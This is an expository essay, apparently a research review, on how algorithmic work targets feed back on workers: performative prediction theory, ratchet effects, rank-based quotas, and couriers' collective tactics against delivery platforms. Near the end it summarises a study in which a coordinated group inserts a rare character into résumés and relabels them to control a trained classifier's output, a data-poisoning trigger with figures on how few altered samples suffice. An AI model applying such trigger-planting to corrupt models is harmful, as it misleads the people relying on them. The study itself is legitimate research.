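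Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$ and did not settle for large ones. Here $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $\beta$ was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. Only one tested value, 0.01, was below that limit, but retraining also settled above the limit. The guarantee is therefore conservative, at least for these borrowers, though the researchers had written the rule for how the borrowers responded.

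### How far stable is from optimal

When the loss is strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points cannot be very far apart:

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|_2 \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ is an optimal point, $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is a stable one, and $L_z$ limits how fast the loss can change as a data point moves. The bound can be loose. If no worker's output ever differs from the prediction by more than 40 units, $L_z$ is 40 and the bound allows a gap of 60 units between the two points. In the basic warehouse example the actual gap is zero, because no target predicts the output it produces better than 120 does.

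Retraining can settle on a target that isn't the most accurate one when the target also affects how predictable people are. Suppose each one-unit rise in the target lowers the variance of workers' output (the average squared distance from the mean) by 1. Retraining still ends at 120, because it depends only on their average output. But a target of 128 has a lower average squared error. Workers produce 126 on average under it, so the prediction is off by 2, which adds 4 to the error, while the variance falls by 8. The higher target is therefore more accurate, but only because it makes workers' output more alike.

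Perdomo and colleagues' own example is a coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. If the coin would lean towards one side by $\mu$ without the forecast's influence, the forecast leans that way by $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ at the stable point and $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ at the optimal one. When $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, these leans are 0.25 and about 0.33. Again, the optimal forecast shifts the odds more, which is a reason to be careful with methods that seek the optimal point by anticipating how people will respond.

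### Stable and harmful

Suppose injuries rise once people average more than 110 units an hour. The warehouse passes that pace in the third round and then settles at 120. The loop is now stable, because the prediction is correct on average and retraining changes nothing, but more people are getting hurt than at a slower pace.

As injuries increase, the gap between predicted and actual output shrinks towards zero, so the software's own accuracy figures would make the system appear to improve. Faster convergence or a more accurate model would not help, because the loss compares predicted output with actual output and does not measure injuries. Fybish and Susnjak describe a much starker case from medicine, in which a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the death then counts as a correct prediction.

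Harm can even raise the target, because workers who leave through injury or dismissal drop out of the data. If their absence raises the recorded average by one unit in each round, the update becomes $31 + 0.75\theta$ and the target settles at 124 instead of 120. The target rises by four units rather than one because each increase leads workers to do more, which raises the next target.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the outcomes a system observes can undermine the guarantee of reaching the stable point. The paper proposes training against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the result within a bounded distance of the true stable point. A warehouse that tried this would need to estimate how its former workers would have performed, and it would still be predicting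 output rather than injuries.

### Habits and slow responses

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model immediately and that their response depends only on that model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model.

When people respond slowly, the target can still settle at the same level. Suppose they move only a fifth of the way each round towards the output that the warehouse formula gives. The target still settles at 120, but the first increase is 1 unit instead of 5, and the target takes 59 updates instead of 11 to come within one unit of 120. With weekly updates, that is more than a year, and no single increase looks alarming.

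Habits that build on themselves are more serious. Suppose each extra unit on the target adds 0.6 units of output, and each extra unit of last round's output adds another 0.6, because working fast has started to feel normal. Since the target is last round's output, each extra unit of output in one round leads to 1.2 extra units in the next. An increase of 5 grows to 6, then 7.2, then about 8.6. A firm that tried a new target for one round would see a response of only 0.6 units per unit of target and might wrongly conclude that the loop will settle.

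Brown and colleagues use an example of this form to show that memory calls for a stricter condition:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{1+\beta/\gamma}.$$

In this version, $\varepsilon$ covers the response to past behaviour as well as to the model. With squared error, $\varepsilon$ must be below one half instead of below 1.

They also adapted the credit simulation to include three groups, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. With $\varepsilon$ at 25, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. When the lender waited for everyone to catch up before retraining, the difference was 2.09%. Waiting reduced the number of retraining rounds but increased the total time to settle.

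### Neural networks and older data

The original theorem rarely applies to neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to be strongly convex in the network's predictions. Workers respond to the target they are given, not to the network's parameters, and two networks with different parameters may give every worker the same target. Squared error meets the new condition even when a neural network makes the predictions.

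Their condition for convergence is

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1,$$

where $M$ is the steepest slope the loss can have and $C$ limits how much rarer a model can make any kind of case in the data. This $\varepsilon$ uses a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence. It is finite only if the outcomes that occur under one model can also occur under every other. A warehouse would fail that requirement if some people produced fewer than 90 units under a low target and nobody did under a high one. If the set of functions that the networks can represent isn't convex, retraining is only sure to get close to a stable point.

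Training on older data as well can help retraining settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that the original convergence rate is the best possible guarantee for a system that uses only the latest data. They also show that, in a setting close to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the limit on feedback strength from 1 to about 1.155 without moving the stable points.

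Averaging works better for a loop whose targets swing up and down than for one whose targets keep rising. In the runaway warehouse, where people always work 5 units above the target, averaging two rounds would slow the rise to about 3.3 units a round but would not stop it.

### Several systems at once

Retraining may not settle when several companies predict the same people's behaviour. Suppose riders work for two delivery platforms, and each extra delivery per hour that either platform expects raises their pace by 0.6 deliveries per hour on both. If only one platform retrained, its predictions would settle. If both retrain on the riders' actual pace, the combined feedback is 1.2 and neither platform's predictions settle, although each platform might test its own system and find nothing wrong.

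Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several learners whose predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a forecast of a clear road fills it with cars. Each learner adjusts its model a little in every round instead of refitting it completely. With small enough adjustments, the learners converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed size of adjustment, the system can become chaotic if the learners' combined influence is large enough. Two nearly identical starting points can then lead to paths that repeatedly come close and separate, which makes long-range forecasts useless.

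In their simulations, a learning rate of 0.05 with a combined influence of 14 produced chaos, while low enough learning rates led to the stable point. Adding noise to the data changed neither result. A single learner with enough influence can also cause chaos. These results seem more relevant to delivery apps that forecast traffic on the same streets than to a warehouse target. Workers try to match the warehouse target, so it is more likely to rise than to fluctuate.

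### When the feedback is strong

Most of these guarantees require people to respond weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". They point out that responses jump whenever someone acts on a cut-off, as when a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk. A warehouse that warns everyone below a fixed rate also uses a cut-off.

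Strong feedback can also make stable models hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning that a solution exists but no known method finds it quickly in every case.

One solution is to choose between models at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have fitted the combined data better. In the warehouse where people give up on any target above 110, no single target is stable, but the firm could set the target at 110 on half the days and slightly above 110 on the others. Output would be 120 on half the days and 100 on the rest, and no fixed target would predict the combined record noticeably better than the mixture does. Farina and Perdomo prove that approximately stable mixtures exist however people respond, provided the loss is convex, and that a firm can find one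 after trying relatively few models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to people who respond to the whole history of models.

A workforce seems unlikely to tolerate targets that keep moving above and below the level at which people give up. Still, the example shows that stability is a weak requirement, since this mixture is stable even though on half the days people have given up.

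Hardt instead changes the update rule. A large enough penalty on high predictions makes retraining settle even under strong positive feedback. Where retraining would have settled anyway, the penalty lowers the end point.

Even when feedback is weak enough for a loop to settle, it increases the amount of data a system needs to give reliable ranges, such as a range that contains nine out of ten workers' outputs. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) find that once retraining has settled, this amount grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, where $L$ is the sensitivity of the data on a scale they define. A sensitivity of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as no feedback, and 0.9 requires about a hundred times as much. At 1 or above, no method can guarantee a useful range in every case.

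### Whether anyone has measured the response

None of these works reports a measured $\varepsilon$ for a system in real use, let alone for a work target. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real data on response maps are very difficult to collect, so researchers mostly rely on invented or partly invented responses, like those of the borrowers in the credit simulation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice how sensitive a population is, or even whether it responds in a fixed way. They suggest reading their theorems as statements about what happens if the response is weak enough.

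Farina and Perdomo cite studies from medicine, education and online search as evidence that predictions change outcomes. Hardt calls the influence of models in real settings "a first-order term", meaning that it is too large to treat as a small error. But we can know that the effect is large without knowing its size for every possible change in the model.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler quantity, the share of people in a sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction, and illustrates its results with data from the German public employment service. A warehouse could perhaps estimate this share, but it would also need to know how much people changed. If everyone speeds up in response to a higher target, the share is 100% whether they speed up by half a unit for each unit added to the target, in which case the loop settles, or by a full unit, in which case it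 may not.

Swapping targets between comparable shifts would come closer. If output were 7.5 units higher under a target of 110 than under a target of 100, the firm would know that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75. But the theorem needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ that holds for every pair of targets. People might respond more sharply at 130, or give up at 125, and the firm could find out only by setting targets that high.

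## Why a target that is met gets raised

The warehouse formula doesn't account for workers who hold back today to keep their next target down, which economists call the ratchet effect. When this effect is strong, the target rises more slowly. A target is therefore more likely to keep rising when workers can't see how their output today affects the next target, or can't do anything about it.

### Soviet plans and American piece rates

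Soviet planners gave each factory an output target and paid its managers bonuses for reaching it. A factory that met or beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. A manager who could have produced 120 units against a target of 100 therefore had good reason to stop at 102. The economist Joseph Berliner named this the "ratchet principle" in 1957. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

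American factory workers on piece rates, which pay a fixed amount per item, had the same problem. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes accounts that the researcher Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. In one department of a tyre plant, workers pushed their earnings up to $12 a day and the company immediately cut the rate. The workers then treated $7 a day as the most the company would pay and were careful not to exceed it, although they could have produced much more. Another worker told Mathewson that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

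The sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a piecework machine shop in the 1940s and published a study of it in 1952. The men treated about $1.25 an hour as the most anyone should earn, even on jobs where they could have made more. They also often made little effort on jobs with a poor rate, since they had no hope of earning a decent bonus. A manager who looked only at the output figures would have had trouble working out how fast anyone could work.

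### What an extra unit is worth

Weitzman worked out how much of a bonus survives when today's output raises tomorrow's target. A simple version of the model gives the main result. Suppose a worker earns a bonus $b$ for each unit above the target. After each period the firm closes a share $\lambda$ of the gap between the target $q_t$ and the worker's output $y_t$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t).$$

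Now suppose the worker produces one extra unit today and then returns to their usual pace. They earn $b$ today. The next target is $\lambda$ units higher than it would have been, which costs them $\lambda b$. The target then drifts back, so the loss in the following period is $\lambda(1-\lambda)b$, then $\lambda(1-\lambda)^2 b$, and so on. With an interest rate of $r$ per period, these losses are worth

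$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{b\,\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}}{(1+r)^k} = \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda}$$

today. Subtracting them from the bonus leaves the real incentive:

$$b - \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda} = b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is one sixth of $b$. If the bonus is 60 cents, an extra unit earns the worker 60 cents today but costs them 30 cents in the next period, 15 in the one after that, and so on. Discounted to today, the losses total 50 cents, so the worker's net gain is 10 cents.

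The interest rate is per period, so the result depends heavily on how often the firm updates the target. An interest rate of 10% a year is only about 0.18% a week. If software closes half the gap every week, a worker who plans to stay for years keeps about 0.4% of the bonus. A worker with a 5% chance of leaving each week keeps about a tenth, because they may leave before the higher targets apply, and one who is leaving that Friday keeps all of it.

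Weitzman's kind of rule lowers a target after a bad period as readily as it raises one after a good one. The ratchet effect can therefore occur even when targets sometimes fall, because it requires only that workers can see that producing more today will make their later targets higher.

### Why firms find it hard to promise

A firm could avoid the problem by promising to leave the target alone. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes a Soviet planner who knows less than the factory about what the factory can produce. The planner therefore offers incentives instead of ordering a fixed amount, and revises them after seeing how the factory performs. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that this also happens inside private organisations. Contracts are costly to write and nobody can foresee everything that might happen, so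 somebody keeps discretion and can use it to exploit what the others have revealed.

In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, the payoffs are set so that an able worker can lose later by producing a lot at first. A worker rents a food stand from a firm, first for one week and then for two, and keeps the money from sales after paying the fee. Raising the fee works much like raising a quota, since the worker has to sell more before earning anything. The fee is always low in the first week, when the firm doesn't know whether the worker is able or less able. An able worker earns more that week by producing a lot, but the firm can then tell that they could afford a higher fee.

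| Able worker's first week | Fee for the next two weeks | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High output | Low | 105 | 45 |
| High output | High | 69 | 81 |
| Low output | Low | 92.5 | 45 |

Once the firm has seen high output, it gains 36 by raising the fee. An able worker who expects this produces little in the first week and gets 92.5 instead of 69. The firm then gets 45, the same as if it had promised a low fee and kept the promise. The worker gets 12.5 less than if the firm had kept such a promise, and no one else gains that amount.

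A firm that makes such a promise can still get around it. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, list several ways firms have done this in the history of piecework: hiring new staff at a lower rate, moving experienced staff to new jobs, or reclassifying the work. Firms also have good reasons to keep targets open to change. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied a warehouse with 75 work areas, each with its own target. New machinery, software and products kept changing how hard the work in each area was, so a target that was fair one year could be far too easy or too hard the next. Recent output was the easiest guide to setting a better one.

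### When everyone's pace sets the target

Suppose the firm gives all its workers the same target and updates it from their average output. In a group of $N$ workers, one person's extra unit raises the average by only $1/N$, so the later losses to that person shrink by the same factor. Extending Weitzman's formula in this way gives a real incentive of

$$b\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}\right).$$

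Abeler and colleagues use the same scaling in a published model where a group's average sets the target, though their bonus depends on the ratio of output to the target. They prove that workers in such a group still hold back somewhat compared with colleagues who have no influence on the target.

The table below keeps the bonus at 60 cents, with $r = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. It assumes that people produce 100 units with no incentive and 130 with the full bonus, and that output rises linearly with the incentive in between.

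| Workers whose output sets the target | What an extra unit really earns | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 105 |
| 5 | 50 cents | 125 |
| 50 | 59 cents | 129.5 |

With 50 workers, the incentive is about $0.98b$. A worker who holds back one unit gives up 60 cents now to save one cent later, so hardly anyone would do it. An extra unit still causes 50 cents of losses, but they are now spread over 50 people at one cent each, and 49 of them had no say in whether it was produced. Fishermen who share a lake are in a similar position, since each keeps their whole catch while everyone shares the loss from a smaller stock.

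The common target then rises towards 129.5, whereas individual targets would have stopped near 105. In this model it doesn't rise past 129.5, because an extra unit earns the same bonus whatever the target is. If a higher target also makes people work harder, as in the earlier warehouse formula, the target rises further, and whether it levels off depends on how much harder they work.

A firm might well choose a common target because it seems fairer than giving the fastest workers the highest targets. It is fairer in that respect, but it also removes each worker's reason to slow the target's rise.

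### Envelopes in Texas

In an experiment at Texas Tech University, Cardella and Depew compared individual and group evaluation. Participants sat in separate booths and stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, with a break between them. Some were paid 20 cents an envelope throughout. The others started at the same rate but knew that it would fall to 10 cents in the second period if they did too well in the first.

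Doing "too well" meant completing more than 29 envelopes, which about three-quarters of people could manage. In one version, each person's rate depended on their own output. In another, people worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if at least four of them passed 29. Some of these groups could talk for three minutes before starting.

| What decided the later rate | Average envelopes in the first ten minutes | Share who made 29 or fewer |
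|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate was fixed | 34.6 | 24% |
| Each person's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after talking | 31.7 | 53% |

People held back when their own output decided their rate, and 36% of them stopped at exactly 28 or 29. In groups that couldn't talk, output did not differ significantly from output under the fixed rate, apparently because most people hoped others would hold back for them. When groups could talk, much of the effect returned, although people worked in booths and couldn't check whether the others kept to an agreement. The fall in average output after talking was only marginally significant, but the median fell clearly, from 34 to 29.

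This supports the pooled-target formula, with some caveats. The penalty was a lower rate of pay, not a higher target. Participants also knew the exact cut-off, which workers under a software-set target often don't. And a rule that counts how many people pass 29 is easier to coordinate around than an average, so Cardella and Depew treat the effect of talking as an upper bound.

Cardella and Depew found that people who held back in the first ten minutes were also less productive later, because they had less practice. Under the fixed rate, people got much faster with practice, averaging 44.7 envelopes in the second ten minutes.

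### Competition removes the brake

Charness and colleagues ran the food-stand experiment with 159 students in France. Computers played the less able workers, and people played the firms and the able workers. In the basic version, able workers chose high output 93% of the time when the game lasted only one week, but only 38% of the time when two more weeks followed.

They then added competition. In some sessions two firms made offers to each worker, and in others each firm could choose between two workers.

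| Market | Able workers who chose high output at first | Firms that asked for the high fee after seeing high output |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, one worker | 37.9% | 92.5% |
| Two firms for each worker | 100% | 30% |
| Two workers for each firm | 88.4% | 93.8% |

Workers stopped holding back in both kinds of market, for different reasons. With two firms bidding, an able worker could produce a lot and still get a low fee from one of them, which happened 97% of the time. With two workers for each firm, the firm nearly always raised the fee after high output, but most able workers produced a lot anyway. They couldn't be sure of keeping the stand in later weeks, so a low fee was worth less to them. Firms turned first to the other worker in 37% of cases after low output and 9% after high output.

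A warehouse with high turnover and plenty of applicants is probably more like the market where workers compete. If so, its workers have little reason to hold back, and no rival employer protects them from the higher target that follows.

Experiments don't all agree on how much people hold back. Charness and colleagues report that a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri found little holding back, possibly because the game was too complicated for participants to follow. Charness and colleagues deliberately made their own game simpler.

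### A real warehouse where few people held back

Complexity mattered even more at work. In the warehouse with 75 work areas, Abeler and colleagues ran a trial with 1,294 new employees who earned a bonus for speed. For about half of them, pace in weeks four to six counted for half of their target in weeks seven to nine. The rest couldn't influence their targets during those weeks. According to Weitzman's formula, the first group should have slowed down.

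Their output was 0.1% lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet these workers did respond to money, as output had risen by about 12.5% when the warehouse first introduced the bonus. From responses like this one, Abeler and colleagues estimated that workers who fully understood the scheme would have slowed down by at least 5.5%.

A ten-month trial with 1,447 workers tested a shared target. The researchers randomly chose 40% of the workers, and this group's average speed each month set everyone's targets for the next. The chosen workers were about 1.0% slower than the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect was larger in small groups, as the pooled-target formula predicts. It was about 2% when about five people set a target and 0.8% when about 44 did, but even a 2% slowdown does little to keep targets from rising.

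People seem to have kept up their pace because most of them didn't notice the trade-off. The researchers later asked some of the same workers to click a button for money under a similar scheme, and only 19% mentioned the effect on later targets when they described the best strategy. Under a plainer scheme that subtracted earlier earnings from later ones, 44% mentioned it. Fear of dismissal doesn't seem to explain the workers' pace, because the firm did not dismiss people for being slow, and someone could work 30% below the average without attracting extra attention.

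The firm benefited from the confusion. Abeler and colleagues estimate that it would have had to pay at least 30% more in bonuses to get the same effort from workers who understood the scheme. They also calculate that workers could be worse off if everyone understood it, because the firm might then set targets so high that nobody earned a bonus. Individual targets won't reliably slow a loop when people don't understand how the targets work. The firm had explained this scheme to its workers in detail, and the software that sets a delivery deadline or a picking rate is often harder to understand.

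Raising targets may hurt managers less than the theory suggests. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and finds strong evidence that targets rise after good performance. But managers who did well tended to find their next target less difficult, so the study rejects the idea that good performance is punished. The next target could be easier if it rises by less than performance has improved. For example, a manager whose results rise from 100 to 110 and whose target rises from 100 to 105 has a higher target that is easier to meet. The easier period is short, though, if results stay at 110 and each new target closes half the remaining gap, because the next targets are 107.5 and then 108.75.

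### Updates that only go up

The update rules described so far can both raise and lower a target. A ratchet, in the strict sense, raises a target when people meet it but lowers it less, or not at all, when they miss it. A manager can start using one without meaning to, by treating a good week as proof that a pace is possible and a bad week as a lapse.

Such a rule turns luck into a higher target. Suppose average output in the warehouse is $30 + 0.75T$, as before, but is 4 units higher in half the weeks and 4 units lower in the rest, depending on what customers order. If the target moves equally readily in both directions, it hovers around 120. If it can only rise, it goes up after good weeks until even a good week is just enough to meet it:

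$$30 + 0.75T + 4 = T, \qquad T = 136.$$

Four units of luck have added 16 to the target, because people do more work each time it rises, which allows another rise. People now average 132, so they fall short by 8 units in a bad week. A milder bias also raises the target. If the firm closes half the gap after a good week and a quarter of it after a bad one, the target hovers around 125.

Luck can raise a target based on past output even when people don't respond to the target. Suppose weekly output varies around 100 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and the firm uses the best week on record as its target. The target will average about 109 after a year and about 111 after five years, even though nobody has become faster and hardly any week comes near it.

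### Cut-offs that move with the crowd

Some firms judge workers by a relative threshold, a cut-off defined by rank among co-workers. Amazon, for example, has used the slowest five percent as a cut-off in its warehouses. If a hundred people all speed up by ten units an hour, five of them are still the slowest five percent. Everyone could meet a fixed target of 90 units an hour, but under a rank cut-off, a worker below the line can rise above it only if a colleague falls below it.

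A target can depend on rank even when it looks like an ordinary number. Stephens testified that, before the pandemic, Amazon set its warehouse rates at a level that 75% of employees had already met. Suppose eight workers normally handle 80, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 106 and 110 units an hour. Six of them reach 90, so the target is 90. To be safe, everyone wants to be at least 2 units above the target, so the three workers below 92 speed up to 92.

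Six of the eight workers now reach 92, so that becomes the target. The slowest three then move up to 94, and the target follows. It rises by 2 in every round and stands at 100 after five. By then the worker who used to handle 80 units is aiming for 102. At every step, the firm can truthfully say that at least three-quarters of its staff already meet the target.

A fixed target of 90 would have made three people speed up only once. Under the rank rule, the safety margin people leave becomes part of the next target, so the target keeps rising until enough of them can't or won't keep up.

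Ranking workers also makes it harder for them to hold back together. When the target is based on the average, a worker who breaks an agreement to go slowly costs 49 colleagues a cent each. With a cut-off for the slowest five percent, that worker could cause one colleague to lose their job, and everyone has to worry about being that colleague.

### Who remains in the data

When slow workers leave, the average rises, and hiring replacements barely lowers it. Suppose a hundred workers have paces spread evenly from 80 to 120 units an hour. If the five slowest leave, the average goes from 100 to 101, and hiring five people who average 100 brings it down only to 100.95. The workers who were just above those five are now the slowest.

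Slower workers may also quit. Abeler and colleagues have records from a second warehouse, where the same firm based targets on the previous month's average speed. In the second half of 2014, workers there who were one standard deviation faster than average left at about 60% of the usual rate, after adjusting for how long they had been employed. In the main warehouse, which did not yet pay a speed bonus, the figure was about 91%, so speed made little difference to who left. This fits the idea that slower workers give up when targets keep moving, but the two sites may have differed in other ways, and the link between speed and leaving at the second warehouse was weaker over the following six months.

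Injuries distort the data differently, because the people who get hurt aren't necessarily slow. Suppose someone handles 125 units an hour for a year, then injures their back and leaves. The software has a year of records showing that a person can work at that pace, but none from the months when the injury kept them from working. If they later take a slower job elsewhere, their new pace never enters the average.

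## How workers push back and what the system learns from it

Workers who stay can also change the data on purpose. They may refuse orders, slow down together or enter false delivery times, and the software treats all of this as information about the job. Some of these tactics make a target look too tight, while others make it look easy to meet.

### What each tactic adds to the record

Suppose a platform allows 30 minutes for a delivery. Half of the deliveries take 28 minutes and half take 34. To avoid a penalty, riders who are running late tap "delivered" at 30 minutes and hand over the food four minutes later. The average delivery takes 31 minutes, but the software records an average of 29. If the platform uses the recorded average as the next deadline, riders will have one minute less than before, when accurate times would have given them one minute more.

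Sharing an account can also make a target look achievable. When two people take turns on one account, the platform records one rider working for twelve hours without slowing down. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) lists 30 documented cases of people acting together to influence an algorithm, including truck drivers who shared log-ins for the devices that track their driving.

Their list also includes Chinese delivery riders who use WeChat groups to trade traffic news and tips. Here the recorded times are accurate, because a good shortcut does save time. But if the deadline gets shorter as a result, riders outside the group have to meet it without the shortcut. Running red lights also shortens the recorded times.

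Workers can push pay up by refusing work together, though perhaps not for long. If delivery riders all decline an order, the platform can't fill it on the terms offered. If they all log off, it has too few riders in the area. Software that ties fares to the number of drivers online will then raise fares. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) describes a model in which drivers log off when fares are low and return once fares have risen, so fares move in cycles. In that model, a price floor ends the cycles.

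A single rider can use many of the tactics that tighten a target. Tapping "delivered" early protects that rider today but later leaves everyone with a shorter deadline. Refusing an order, by contrast, costs the rider money today and mostly helps others. Bonifacio (2024), in *Imbricated to Platforms*, drew on seven months as a Glovo courier in Milan and 21 interviews with riders. He found that the more strategic riders were mostly improving their own results, in ways that platforms partly foresaw and tolerated.

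### Refusing orders on DoorDash

In 2019, two DoorDash drivers noticed that when one driver declined an order, the platform seemed to offer it to another for slightly more money. They started #DeclineNow, a campaign that asked drivers to refuse any order below $7. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that it didn't take many drivers to make a difference in the pair's fairly small Pennsylvania market.

Sigg and colleagues built a model of the campaign. The platform offers each order to a random idle driver, starting at $4. Members of the campaign refuse it until the price reaches $7, and other drivers accept any price. Each refusal adds 25 cents, so a member accepts the order only if the first thirteen offers all go to members. If 90% of idle drivers are members, this happens about a quarter of the time. If half are members, it happens about once in 8,000 orders.

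These odds matter much less when drivers are scarce. If there are more orders than drivers can handle, no other driver is free to take a refused order, so its price rises until the member accepts it. Assuming the paper's estimates of two orders an hour and $3.60 in car costs per order, a member earns $6.80 an hour after costs, compared with 80 cents for a driver who accepts every order.

When drivers are plentiful, non-members take most of the orders at prices that members' refusals have raised. The average driver still gains, but members can earn less than non-members. Sigg and colleagues therefore suggest that members work in shifts, so that fewer of them compete for orders at once.

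This simulation models pay and did not involve real drivers or test deadlines. The simulated platform does not use refusals to adjust later offers, and it starts the next order at $4 again. In a target-setting loop, refusals could make later targets easier only if the platform took them into account when setting its next starting price or deadline.

### What platform managers notice and do

In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) asked 17 current and former managers of delivery platforms how they respond to such tactics. The managers gave 37 interviews in total and had worked for ten food and grocery platforms between them.

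Managers often noticed a tactic by luck, sometimes a week or two late. They relied on oddities in the data, such as a courier completing an unusually high number of orders in a short time. They discovered some tactics only after couriers across a whole market had started using them.

The managers then had to work out what was going on by checking their own systems for faults and comparing different kinds of data, such as a courier's reported location and the phone mast their phone was using. They sorted the tactics into gaming, fraud and industrial action. Faking a location was gaming, and marking food as delivered without delivering it was fraud. A mass log-off could be gaming if couriers wanted to trigger higher fees, or industrial action if they were protesting. One manager said that if couriers gave no notice, the company might assume a competitor was paying more.

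Platforms' responses depended on their priorities. Some managers recalled that their companies had ignored fraud while growing quickly. Later, one platform capped the fee for an order at £45 to stop couriers from pushing fees up by refusing work. It also introduced a two-digit handover code. One manager said this cut the share of orders that couriers marked as delivered but customers never received from about 2% to about 0.2%.

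A handover code should also stop riders from tapping "delivered" early. In the example above, the software would then record the true average of 31 minutes, which would make the next deadline longer. But riders could no longer avoid penalties by tapping early, and might hurry instead.

Managers worried mainly about how strikes would affect customers and publicity. One put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at "like 13k" and called it "peanuts". When too few couriers are online, some platforms automatically remove restaurants from the app. This reduces the number of orders instead of making more of them late, so a strike may barely change the delivery times used to set the next deadline.

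Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers can strengthen the system they are resisting, because the platform closes the gaps they find. The researchers call this an "unwitting form of free labor". Couriers who never used a tactic suffer too, since the fee cap and closer location tracking apply to everyone. Open strikes sometimes led to talks, so the researchers suggest that strikes may help workers more than covert tricks do.

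The interviews are good evidence that platforms change their rules in response to workers, but not of how often workers succeed. Managers can describe only the tactics they have noticed, so the interviews miss any that remain undetected. The sample may also be unusual, because only nine of the 89 people first approached agreed to take part, and the other eight participants came through contacts and referrals. The study has no company data to check participants' accounts against, and it doesn't trace how any tactic affected later deadlines. Most of the learning it describes is done by managers and engineers who write new rules, rather than by software retraining on data that workers have changed.

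### How large a group has to be

Retraining gives workers a way to influence the software directly. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study how many people must act together to change what a model learns. A share $\alpha$ of the population agrees to alter its data, and the firm trains on the mixture

$$\mathcal{P} = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}^* + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{P}_0,$$

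where $\mathcal{P}^*$ is the group's altered data and $\mathcal{P}_0$ is what people produce without any agreement.

Suppose freelancers want a platform's model to label them as web developers. They all put the same rare mark in their résumés and give those résumés the label they want. The group's success, $S(\alpha)$, is the chance that the trained model gives this label to a random person who adds the mark. If a share $\xi$ of ordinary résumés already has the mark, and the firm fits the best possible classifier, then

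$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

If the group controls 1% of a platform's 100,000 résumés and the mark appears by chance in 0.1% of the others, the group supplies 1,000 marked résumés and everyone else supplies 99. Among résumés that look the same, the model chooses the most common label. At worst, the 99 ordinary résumés cancel out 99 of the group's, so the group succeeds at least 90.1% of the time. With only 100 members, the group would supply about as many marked résumés as everyone else, and the bound would guarantee almost no success.

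The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. Inserting an unusual character every twenty words and changing the labels reliably controlled the model's output, with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés altered. When the researchers changed only the text, they had to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target label, and even then the model didn't consistently rank that label first.

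Riders can't hide a mark in a delivery time, and doing so wouldn't help, because they need to change the recorded time itself. Small groups may still have influence where predictions rely on local data. If 100 of a platform's 10,000 weekly deliveries go to one hospital, riders who make 60 of them supply most of the data for that address but only 0.6% of the platform's total.

### Moving an average

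A pooled target takes many more people to move. Hardt and colleagues also derive a bound for models with a convex loss. For a target that equals average output, it comes down to simple arithmetic. If people average $\mu_0$ and members of the group produce $m$, the share needed to move the average to $\theta^*$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{|\theta^*-\mu_0|}{|\theta^*-m| + |\theta^*-\mu_0|}.$$

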